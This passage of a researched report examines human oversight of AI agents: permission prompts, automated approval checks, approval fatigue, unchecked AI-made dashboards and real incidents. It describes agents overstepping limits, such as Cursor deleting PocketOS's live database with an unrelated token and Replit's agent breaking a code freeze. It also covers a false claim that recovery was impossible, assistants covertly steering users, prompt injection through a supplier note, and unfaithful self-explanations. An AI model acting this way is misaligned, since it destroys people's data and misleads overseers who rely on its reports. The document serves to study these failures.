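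The March evaluation also suggests that the 89% may be optimistic for everyday overreach. The check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented to it. A user might have asked Claude to clean up some proposed changes, for instance, without agreeing that it could overwrite the project's history. These cases are harder to judge than a clearly dangerous command that appears from nowhere. Independent stress-testing has also found that automated permission checks miss some actions that go too far, according to Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

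Anthropic sells the product and published the experiment when announcing a new default. The announcement gives no examples of the commands, so readers cannot judge how clear the danger was. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to confirm every few steps does not keep them safe. He notes that the check still let through 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation, above all of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

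The last objection is that the task was programming. Researchers outside the AI companies have run experiments on more ordinary work.

### Experiments with office tasks

Yan analysed answers from 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the tasks required, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

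One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreaching ones. The 40% includes a phone call to confirm a flight, which 88% approved and many people would find helpful. Without the call, the figure is 32%. About a third of the group let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and a similar share let it read their bank transactions.

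In a second group of 44 participants, a model reviewed each of the 18 actions first. It let eight run and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants approved 46% of the overreach, even though they had 10 prompts to answer instead of 18. This setup is close to one in which an automated check refers the actions it blocks to the user. The prompts described each action neutrally, and prompts that explained why the model had objected might work better.

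In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested what an approval prompt should show. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the assistant to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a normal approval prompt gives no sign of a problem.

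The researchers had 80 unpaid volunteers each decide on 12 requests involving email, calendars, cloud documents and purchasing. Half of the requests broke a limit the user had set. The volunteers were in four groups of 20, and each group saw a different prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
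| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts, which suggests that many people who approved unsafe requests lacked information rather than attention. The benefit of rearranging the same facts is uncertain. It was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

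In the refund case, adding the order owner's name to the prompt would probably help the support worker more than telling her to concentrate.

More careful review also takes longer and leads people to refuse more legitimate requests. Suppose a department handles 1,000 requests, of which 10 are unsafe. If staff behaved as the volunteers did, with the last prompt in the table they would approve two or three unsafe requests instead of five or six. But they would also refuse about 140 legitimate requests instead of about 80, and spend nearly five more hours on the prompts. These estimates are rough because the groups were small.

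The people in both experiments did better than Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of the dangerous commands. They only had to review requests, whereas Anthropic's testers were in the middle of other work. Bad requests were also common in both experiments, making up 39% of the actions in Yan's study and half of those in the other. At work, a clerk may approve hundreds of harmless requests before a bad one appears. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when bad requests are that rare. Anthropic's experiment more realistically reflects how rarely danger appears, but the other two are closer to most office work.

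### Why people approve

Researchers usually attribute these failures to alarm fatigue and automation bias. Alarm fatigue, called approval fatigue when the warnings are permission prompts, sets in when people get so many warnings, nearly all of them false alarms, that they stop paying attention. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little, and it can affect even someone who has seen only one prompt.

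Approval fatigue is partly learned. Each prompt interrupts the work and almost every approval turns out fine, so people learn that reading the prompt makes no difference. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Refusing can also seem pointless. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

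*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user let the agent act without asking, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

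These two problems need different remedies. Fewer prompts might relieve fatigue, but would not help someone who cannot tell what a command does.

The evidence for automation bias comes from people who had few or no prompts to answer. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks such as choosing a job candidate, with help from an assistant that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the deception and 2.7% identified it correctly, although about three quarters felt confident they could spot AI risks. The researchers suggest that people who delegate a task shift from asking whether it is safe to asking whether it is done. Security warnings often increased trust in the assistant, because people took them as a sign of openness.

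Expertise is not a reliable protection either. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 experienced analysts worked with an agent secretly instructed to favour one of two reasonable methods at each of four decisions. The analysts chose the favoured method 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected without influence. When the agent argued against a preference they had already stated, they switched 60% of the time. But both methods were defensible, as TecnoAndroid notes, so the analysts may simply have been persuaded by a good argument. The result is evidence that agents influence experts, but not that experts miss dangerous actions.

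*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which drew on interviews and other preliminary work with 12 people, found that users often do not notice lapses in their oversight. Yan's participants reported high control under every arrangement, including those that let more overreach through. A manager will therefore learn little by asking staff whether they still read the prompts, and would learn more by occasionally slipping in a harmless fake request, as Anthropic did.

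### Approvals and harm in real sessions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. In March, the company reported a 93% approval rate for prompts.

A 97% approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The difference between the approval rates for commands and plans is better evidence, but users may reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because it is unsafe. People probably think harder about plans, which come up less often and are easier to understand than commands, but the two rates cannot show how much harder.

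The settings people choose are better evidence that many have given up on approval prompts. In June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. For these users, the alternative to an automated check is often no check at all, rather than careful human review.

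Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

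These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 automated ones. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 automated ones would contain serious harm, and auto mode would be slightly worse overall despite its lower percentage. If automated sessions were instead flagged less often than manual ones, auto mode would do even better than the percentages suggest. Anthropic has not published the flagging rates needed to compare the two modes overall. The data come only from accounts that allow Anthropic to use their data for training and analysis.

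Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where mistakes are more likely and more damaging, so manual sessions might contain more harm even if people reviewed actions well. Some harmful commands in manual sessions may also have run without a prompt because a user's own broad rule allowed them. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules, which may explain part of its advantage.

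The comparison is still useful because it comes from real work in which people had something to lose. Its result is in the same direction as the experiment's, but it cannot show how much harm a company would avoid by switching.

### Automated checks become the default

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through other companies' cloud services could still opt in, and Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. From Claude Code version 2.1.283, the new default no longer depends on the customer's plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

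On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators will get an email before their organisation's default changes. Anthropic says automatic approval is already the default in the Cowork side panel in Chrome.

The October change therefore brings automated checks to much ordinary office work, but the published data on their safety cover only Claude Code. Anthropic says it used its test findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products. It has not published an equivalent of the 1,053-tester experiment for email, customer records or payments.

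The check may also be unable to detect some office errors. As Anthropic described it in March, the check receives the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls, but not the results of those calls. This keeps hostile text in the results away from the check, but it also prevents the check from detecting whether the model looked up an identifier or made it up. In the refund case, the check could not distinguish the right order number from the transposed one, because it would not receive the result of find_order.

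If an organisation requires approval for a connector action, no mode of Claude Code approves it automatically, as long as the setting reaches the session. Auto mode also returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. A reviewer could face one of these changes after weeks without seeing an approval prompt, and none of these experiments tested how well people review actions in that situation.

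## Whether people check the artifacts they are given

A permission prompt at least forces somebody to make a decision. People can use a finished dashboard or report without checking it, so any check depends on their own habits. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (February 2026) counted how often some of these habits appeared in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026.

### What Anthropic counted

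The index starts from 24 behaviours that two professors, working with Anthropic, chose as signs of skilled AI use. Only 11 of them are visible in a chat, and a Claude model classified every conversation as showing or not showing each one. The sample covers only conversations with several exchanges, so it leaves out anyone who asked for a dashboard and sent no further messages.

Claude produced an artifact in 12.3% of the conversations. The term here covers code and ordinary documents as well as interactive tools.

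| What the user did | Share of all conversations | Difference when there was an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Refined the work over several exchanges | 86% | +9.7 |
| Clarified the goal | about half | +14.7 |
| Gave examples | 41% | +13.4 |
| Identified missing context | about 20% | −5.2 |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | about 16% | −3.1 |

Users also specified a format more often when there was an artifact (+14.5 points) and checked facts less often (−3.7).

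The first three shares come from Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index*. The last two are estimates based on other figures Anthropic published. Users who refined their work were four times as likely as others to identify missing context, a gap of 17.1 points. That implies rates of about 23% for users who refined their work, 6% for others, and 20% overall.

By the same calculation, users identified missing context in about 16% of conversations with artifacts and 21% of those without. The gap is too large to be chance in a sample of this size, but it is small compared with the share of conversations in which users never pointed out anything missing, which was roughly four in five with or without an artifact.

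### Does polish lower scrutiny?

The data are correlational, so they cannot establish The Decoder's claim that polished output "makes users less likely to check for errors". Anthropic lists polish as one of three possible explanations. The other two are that artifact tasks may involve fewer facts to verify, as in designing a screen layout, and that people may test artifacts outside the chat, for example by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

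Users who explain their goal more fully at the start may also have less missing context to point out later. This could produce the largest of the three gaps even if no one is being less careful.

However, users refined their work more often when there was an artifact, and refinement generally goes with more checking. If that link is equally strong for artifacts, the extra refinement should have raised the rate at which users identified missing context by about 1.7 points. Among conversations with similar amounts of refinement, the gap would then be closer to 7 points than 5.

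There is some evidence that people check AI output outside the chat and that polish affects how they judge it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that some scientists read suggested code line by line and compared unfamiliar advice with documentation or forums. These checks would not show up in a chat. In pilot sessions for *TEN* (2025), a study of spreadsheet users, people judging tables rebuilt by AI often concentrated on fonts, spacing and the number of formulas. *The Future of Visualization Dashboards in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) argues that errors are harder to notice in a dashboard than in prose because a dashboard looks authoritative. This is plausible, but the paper did not measure it.

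An experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would give participants the same task and the same wrong figure, and randomly assign them to see it as a plain-text answer, a plainly styled page or a polished page. They would record everything participants did on the computer, including outside the chat, and whether they went on to use the figure. Some participants would instead get a correct figure, to identify people who reject everything.

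If polish lowers scrutiny, people given the polished page should miss more errors than people given the plain one. If the type of task explains Anthropic's gap, the groups should perform alike. If people check artifacts elsewhere, those with a page would question the assistant less but catch the error just as often. Detecting a gap as small as Anthropic's would take about 900 people per group, far more than in any of the experiments below.

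### What people did when researchers watched

In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) had 20 people with no training in charts use ChatGPT to explore data about films or cars, with no time limit. Over 60 sessions, ChatGPT made 178 charts, 42 of them unusable or nearly so. Participants tried to verify the data only three times. That count comes from what they typed, but the researchers also recorded screens and interviewed everyone, and concluded that people rarely verified anything. Participants tended to trust charts that looked clear. Two of them got almost identical line charts of film budgets and takings that showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had plotted the yearly average in one and the yearly total in the other.

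Professionals also missed serious errors. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 employees of a large technology company 30 minutes with an AI agent to predict which workers would leave an employer. The instructions stated that the data did not record who had left. Without intervention, the agent uses activity figures to make up a label for who left, then predicts that label from the same figures. The model scores about 90% because it recovers the rule used to create the label.

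Fifteen participants finished with a working model. Eleven of those models had this flaw, and none of the 11 people who made them noticed it, although four were relatively expert. The researchers questioned participants afterwards, so checks made outside the chat would not explain this result. People who had said beforehand that they trusted AI with such work were more confident in the output, but their work was no better.

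The participants then reviewed a different flawed analysis without AI. The text stated openly that it excluded people who had not adopted the software under study, and 70% of participants noticed that this was wrong. Nobody noticed that the text interpreted a negative correlation when the output beside it showed −0.005, which is practically zero. Participants could find the first error by reading the text alone, but to find the second they had to compare the text with the output.

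People also miss errors in plain text, so polish cannot be the whole explanation. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked 10 marketing and sales professionals to find faults in eight written AI analyses of sales data. Every task carried a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers earned a bonus. Still, participants did not consistently detect any of the flaws. They were more likely to notice faulty logic than omissions, and most did not notice that an analysis of sales peaks ignored holidays.

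A clearer layout may help people notice simple errors. In one task, the AI was supposed to test prices from $800 to $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of 10 people noticed the error when the analysis was in ordinary paragraphs, compared with eight of nine in a second group who saw it as separate steps. When the steps came with alternative methods, only four of nine noticed. The groups are too small to be conclusive, but extra explanation apparently does not always help.

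Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested a way of showing where each figure comes from. They asked 90 people to rate ten statements about an online shop's visitors, four of which were wrong. Two of the errors came from missing filters. One statement gave email's share of visits among people aged 45 to 70, but the figure covered all ages.

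People rated the accuracy of the wrong statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The average rating was 1.63 among those who saw no explanation, 0.03 among those who saw the program code, and −2.17 among those who saw the steps of the analysis. But the steps had the error marked in red, so the last figure mainly shows that people believe a specific warning. The study does not test whether they would notice a missing filter in unmarked steps, which is the harder problem in the workplace.

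People's own accounts are more encouraging. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults for Google and the Ad Council in May 2025 (*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 2026). About 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. This is compatible with the observed behaviour, since someone who checks one answer in twenty could truthfully say the same.

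### Spreadsheets made by people

Unchecked errors are an old problem in offices. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) reports that people fill in 95% to 98% of spreadsheet cells correctly but find only 50% to 80% of the errors when they look for them. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) collects seven audits of spreadsheets in real use. The auditors found errors in 24% of 367 spreadsheets overall, but the more recent audits, which generally used better methods, found them in at least 86%.

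Small error rates add up in a spreadsheet as they do over the steps of an agent's task. Suppose a total depends on 50 formulas, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, and an error in any of them makes the total wrong. The total will then be wrong 64% of the time (1 − 0.98^50). A reviewer who finds 60% of the errors reduces this to 33%, and a second, equally good reviewer reduces it to 15%, if the two do not tend to miss the same errors. Most errors are not disastrous, though. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that two experienced auditors estimated that about 5% of spreadsheets contained a "show stopper".

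People make mistakes too, so it would be unfair to compare AI-made artifacts with perfect human work. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), the best of four AI spreadsheet products scored only 15.4% on 30 especially difficult business tasks. But a person who gets 2% of formulas wrong would also get only 36% of 50-formula spreadsheets entirely right. Neither figure shows whether an ordinary AI-made dashboard has more errors than one made by a colleague.

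Software does not reliably make up for poor human checking either. Aurigemma and Panko found two conventional spreadsheet checkers almost useless on errors that people had made naturally. AI models can do much better, but their results vary. In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro found all 12 planted errors, while two other models found only four. The models were inconsistent at spotting omissions, such as a profit formula without fixed costs. These models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. Omissions in a dashboard may be harder to spot, because the dashboard may never have loaded the missing figures, whereas the fixed costs were in the spreadsheet.

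### A revenue dashboard without refunds

Suppose the sales manager asks Claude for a dashboard of September sales by region. Claude builds one in which every filter and button works. It adds up the orders and shows a total of £500,000 under the heading "Revenue". Customers received £38,000 in refunds, which the company records in a separate table, so the figure should be £462,000.

| Check | What it shows | Does it expose the error? |
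|---|---|---|
| Try every filter and button | They all work | No |
| Add up the regions | £500,000, as on the page | No |
| Compare with August's dashboard | A similar total from the same query | No |
| Compare with a known total from the September accounts | £462,000 | Yes |
| Read the query | It uses the orders table only | Yes, if the reader knows where refunds are |
| Follow a refunded order from the source rows | The page counts £128 for the desk lamp in the refund case, but the shop kept £64 | Yes |
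| Look at the date of the data | The company copied the data on 5 October | Only if the refunds are missing because the copy is too old |

The known total has to come from a separate source. If the accounts figure also came from the orders table, the two would agree and both would be wrong. Similarly, whoever traces an order should pick it from the list of refunds, because the rows behind the dashboard all look normal. Even when the date does not expose the error, it stops people from dismissing a £38,000 difference as late data.

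The manager could also ask Claude whether the total is right, but it might run the same query again. "Did you subtract refunds?" is a much better question, but she would have to think of refunds first, and the experiments suggest that many people would not.

The mistake can change a decision even if everyone knows the total is a little high. Say the West sold £150,000 and refunded £24,000, while the North sold £140,000 and refunded £4,000. The West leads on the dashboard, but after refunds the North is ahead by £136,000 to £126,000. A manager who uses the dashboard to award a bonus will give it to the wrong team.

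### Passing the error to colleagues

The manager knows that she asked for sales, but a finance officer who opens her link without seeing that request may reasonably take "Revenue" to mean sales after refunds. If he copies the £500,000 figure into a board presentation, the next reader will find the same number in two places and may think that one confirms the other.

*One note in three* (2026), an audit whose lead author works for an AI vendor, examined three commercial products that write up consultations for doctors. Two of them recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, yet the note described the patient's rash. That clinician could have caught the error from memory, but a doctor reading the record a year later would have no reason to doubt it.

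Recipients who doubt an artifact must check it themselves. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work to the recipient instead of removing it. One particularly disliked colleagues who send AI-made documents with a note asking the reader to verify them. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports a survey of 1,150 American desk workers, 40% of whom had received AI-made work in the previous month that looked good but lacked substance. Each case took about two hours to resolve. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, and the respondents decided for themselves which work fit that description. About half thought less of the colleagues who had sent it, according to Fortune (2025).

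Programmers have a stricter custom. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of developers' online discussions, found wide support for the rule that whoever submits AI-written code is responsible for it. Under the same rule, the sales manager would compare her total with the accounts before sharing the page, and label the figure "before refunds" if she kept it. This might take her 15 minutes. If 20 colleagues each had to check the total instead, they would spend five hours, and those without access to the refunds table could not check it at all.

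## What incident reports show

In most of the experiments above, the dangerous actions were fake, so approving them caused no losses. Incident reports describe real losses, but they usually come from the customer who suffered the loss or the company that sold the product, and both have reasons to blame somebody else. In the best-documented case, the customer and the company have both made public statements.

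### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and tracking vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its live database. The founder's post of the next day, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this order of events:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system. It was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.
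2. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details it was using. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.
3. For this it needed an API token, which works like a password for software. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
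4. It sent Railway one request, called volumeDelete, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the live database. The database and the volume's backups disappeared from PocketOS's account.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes but still did not know more than 30 hours later whether anyone could recover the data. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS used a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the missing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

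### Four failures in one deletion

Abdelwahab replied for Railway the following Tuesday in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He and Crane agree on most of the facts, so readers can separate the agent's error from the conditions that made it so damaging.

| Failure | What Railway confirms | Would fixing this alone have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete | The agent was trying to fix something unrelated | Yes, nothing would have happened |
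| The token had very broad rights | It gave access to everything in the account | Only if a narrower token excluded the live database |
| The request took effect at once | Deletions through the dashboard already had a 48-hour delay | Yes, Crane noticed in time to undo it |
| The backups went with the volume | They looked unavailable to the customer | Mostly, PocketOS would have lost only the data since its last backup |

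Crane writes that every Railway token is all-powerful, while Abdelwahab lists narrower ones restricted to one workspace, project or environment. Abdelwahab admits that Railway did not make the choice obvious. As he describes them, these tokens limit where the holder can act but not what the holder can do there. PocketOS presumably needed its token to manage the domains of its live service, and a token restricted to the live service could still have deleted the live database.

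Railway could have fixed the immediate deletion earlier. On 13 April another customer lost a volume, according to the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that the same request deletes a volume permanently and that the 48-hour window covers only deletions through the dashboard. It is unclear whether an agent or a person sent that request. A person could have made the same mistake, so the immediate deletion was a weakness in Railway's product whether or not its customers used AI.

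Crane wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. Railway instead chose to delay deletion. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announces that deletions requested by software are now reversible for 48 hours, as in the dashboard. This would have saved PocketOS, whose founder noticed the deletion within minutes, but not a company that lost a volume on Friday afternoon and found out on Monday morning.

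PocketOS had some responsibility too. "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer," Crane wrote in a reply quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*. He had also relied on written rules to prevent destructive actions, but such rules do not block an agent's calls. Railway now recommends its MCP server to customers who use agents. Abdelwahab claims that an agent cannot "go rogue" with this server because it issues short-lived tokens and offers a fixed set of tools. That claim is too strong, since an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong record.

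### Whether PocketOS lost its data

Railway eventually recovered the data. Early reports said that months of it were gone, which was what Crane believed when he wrote his post. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes a later post in which Crane announced the recovery. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed it to ABC News (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). The copies came from "disaster backups" that Railway keeps at another site.

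PocketOS got its data back after about two days, apparently in full. Only Railway has claimed first-hand that the recovery was complete, stating that PocketOS has "all their data." Crane confirmed the recovery but did not say whether every record came back, and PC Gamer describes the restored copy only as a more recent backup.

Both men say that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact, which was on Sunday. But according to Crane's first post, Cooper had replied to him publicly soon after the deletion on Friday. PocketOS's customers did the emergency work during the two-day delay because nobody had told them that a good copy existed.

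### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, a Replit agent that builds software from plain-language descriptions deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin was testing it. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. The database held 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters, but nothing in the software enforced the freeze. Lemkin also had not realised that the test and live versions of the app shared a database. Replit's agent therefore had direct access to live data, whereas PocketOS's agent needed a stray token to get from the test system to the live one.

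The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked, according to the posts in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. An agent without that documentation could easily produce a confident wrong answer without intending to deceive anyone, although SaaStr calls the false statement a lie.

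This second error might have done more damage than the first. If a customer had believed the agent, they would have given up data that was still recoverable. Lemkin told Fortune that next time he would challenge such a claim. He could check this claim because the rollback function did not depend on the agent. Similarly, in the refund case, a support worker would need to check the payment system, rather than ask the assistant, to find out whether a wrong refund could still be cancelled.

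Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and promised a mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. According to its current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they amounted to a true code freeze.

### Why a confession is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain why it had acted. The agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken every principle it was given. Crane called this a written confession and treated it as proof of what went wrong. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" after some queries came back empty, and Fortune reported this as an admission.

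Parts of the PocketOS confession are easy to verify. According to Crane, the rules in it match Cursor's published instructions and the project's own rules. Railway confirms the deletion. But a model can write a convincing apology by finding a conflict between its instructions and the record of its calls, without any information about what caused the call.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that when someone asks a model to explain itself, the model runs a new computation that starts from what it has already written. This computation is not guaranteed to use whatever produced the original action. After a mistaken deletion, a model is likely to write "I guessed instead of verifying" whatever the real cause.

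Researchers have deliberately induced false explanations in experiments. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers found that they could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity to push the model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes invented facts to support the answer and sometimes gave true facts from which the answer did not follow. The researchers knew that their change had caused the answer, but the written reasoning gave a different cause.

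How people ask also matters. Goedecke points out in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin pressed Replit's agent hard and even asked it for a grovelling letter of apology. A model will readily supply one. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* reports that ChatGPT, in a new conversation, apologised for advice it had never given about hiring a giraffe.

Self-explanations can still be useful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text to change their own decision about it, then checked whether the decision changed. Larger models did better, so they could identify some of the evidence they were relying on, but the study warns against treating such answers as direct access to a model's reasoning. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*, OpenAI is also training models to report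 their own bad behaviour, and they do so most of the time. That could help a company discover that an agent broke a rule, which is easier to verify than why it did so.

The full session log would be better evidence of the cause, because it would show what the agent had read before it sent the request and whether any of that text identified the volume as live. An investigator could then recreate the situation with worthless data and run it 100 times with the volume clearly labelled and 100 times with no label. If the agent deleted the labelled volume much less often, missing information was probably part of the cause. Neither Crane nor Railway describes a test like this.

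### A hospital meeting and a shared connector

In September 2024, the AI notetaker Otter.ai joined an online meeting at an Ontario hospital where doctors were discussing liver patients. A doctor who had left the hospital in 2023 was still on the invitation list under his personal email address. He had installed Otter.ai and given it access to his calendar, which let it join the meeting without him.

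After the meeting, the transcription tool emailed a summary and a link to the full transcript to all 65 people on the invitation, according to Scassa in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach*. The transcript contained the names and diagnoses of seven patients. Citing the privacy commissioner's letter, Hannay (2025) reported in *AI bot recorded doctors' meeting, sent patient info* that some recipients no longer worked at the hospital and had no right to the information.

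The notetaker seems to have worked as intended, and the failures lay in what people had connected it to. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the doctor had used a personal address against hospital policy, and the hospital had not withdrawn the invitation. Nobody approved the email before it went out. Another law firm, DWW, says the hospital later cancelled the invitation and told recipients to delete their copies, but this could not undo the disclosure to those who had already read them.

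The participants learned of the recording only because the notetaker emailed them. If it had sent its summary only to the absent doctor, the hospital might never have known about the recording, and there would be no incident report to study.

The other case involved an MCP server that Asana launched on 1 May 2025 for its project-management software. On 4 June the company found a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to users in another. Asana took the server offline from 5 to 17 June, according to Lyons of The Register. *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (SANS NewsBites, 2025) notes that customers then had to reconnect by hand.

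The data at risk included projects, teams and tasks, according to UpGuard (2025). The cause was a fault in Asana's code, so a more capable model or a more careful user would not have prevented it. Even when a connector uses each person's own permissions, it relies on the company running the connected service to keep its customers' data separate. In the refund case, a support worker could check every order number properly and the shop's data could still leak to another retailer through the same connector.

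All four incidents happened to people using products on the market. Incident collections sometimes list such cases alongside failures in AI developers' own safety tests, where testers may remove safeguards or set up an opportunity for the model to misbehave. Test failures can show what a model might do, sometimes before any customer is harmed. They should not count as customer incidents unless the test damaged someone's real systems.

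### Prompt injection

Unlike these incidents, prompt injection usually requires an attacker. A model receives both its user's request and the contents of an email or web page as text, so it may obey an instruction that an outsider wrote. The possible damage depends on what the assistant can do. If it can both read confidential files and send messages, it can give an outsider an employee's access, because the outsider only has to get it to read some text. An assistant that can't send anything out may still mislead its user, but the files stay inside the company, and one that sees nothing private has little to leak. Companies may also fail to notice these attacks, because every call may look ordinary in the audit log.

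### How incidents get into collections

Several organisations collect AI incidents, mostly from press reports, and errors in those reports can remain in the collections. The AI Incident Database holds a copy of an early article saying that PocketOS had lost months of data. The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage. The outage figure probably comes from Crane's post, where 30 hours is the time between the deletion and his writing about it. His customers were running again by then, using old data.

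Incident collections from companies that sell AI security need at least as much care. PointGuard AI's *Asana AI Feature Exposes Cross-Tenant Data via Logic Flaw* wrongly expands MCP as "multi-customer processing". It also reports that customers saw other companies' information in late May, whereas Asana says it found the bug itself in June and describes only a possible exposure.

Some records are much better. The AI Incident Database also holds *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), an official letter to the hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. The commissioner wrote it because the hospital had reported the breach under a health-privacy law. A furniture shop whose assistant emailed one customer's address to another might never tell anyone. Industries with reporting duties will therefore seem to have more incidents than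 those without them.

Dramatic incidents are also more likely to become public. Crane's post had 6.8 million views within days, while the dashboard that leaves out refunds might never attract attention. Suppose assistants wrongly delete 40 databases and send 20,000 wrong refunds in a year. If half of the deletions become public but only one refund in 1,000 does, a collection of public incidents will contain 20 of each. Readers might conclude that the two are equally common, although wrong refunds are 500 times as common.

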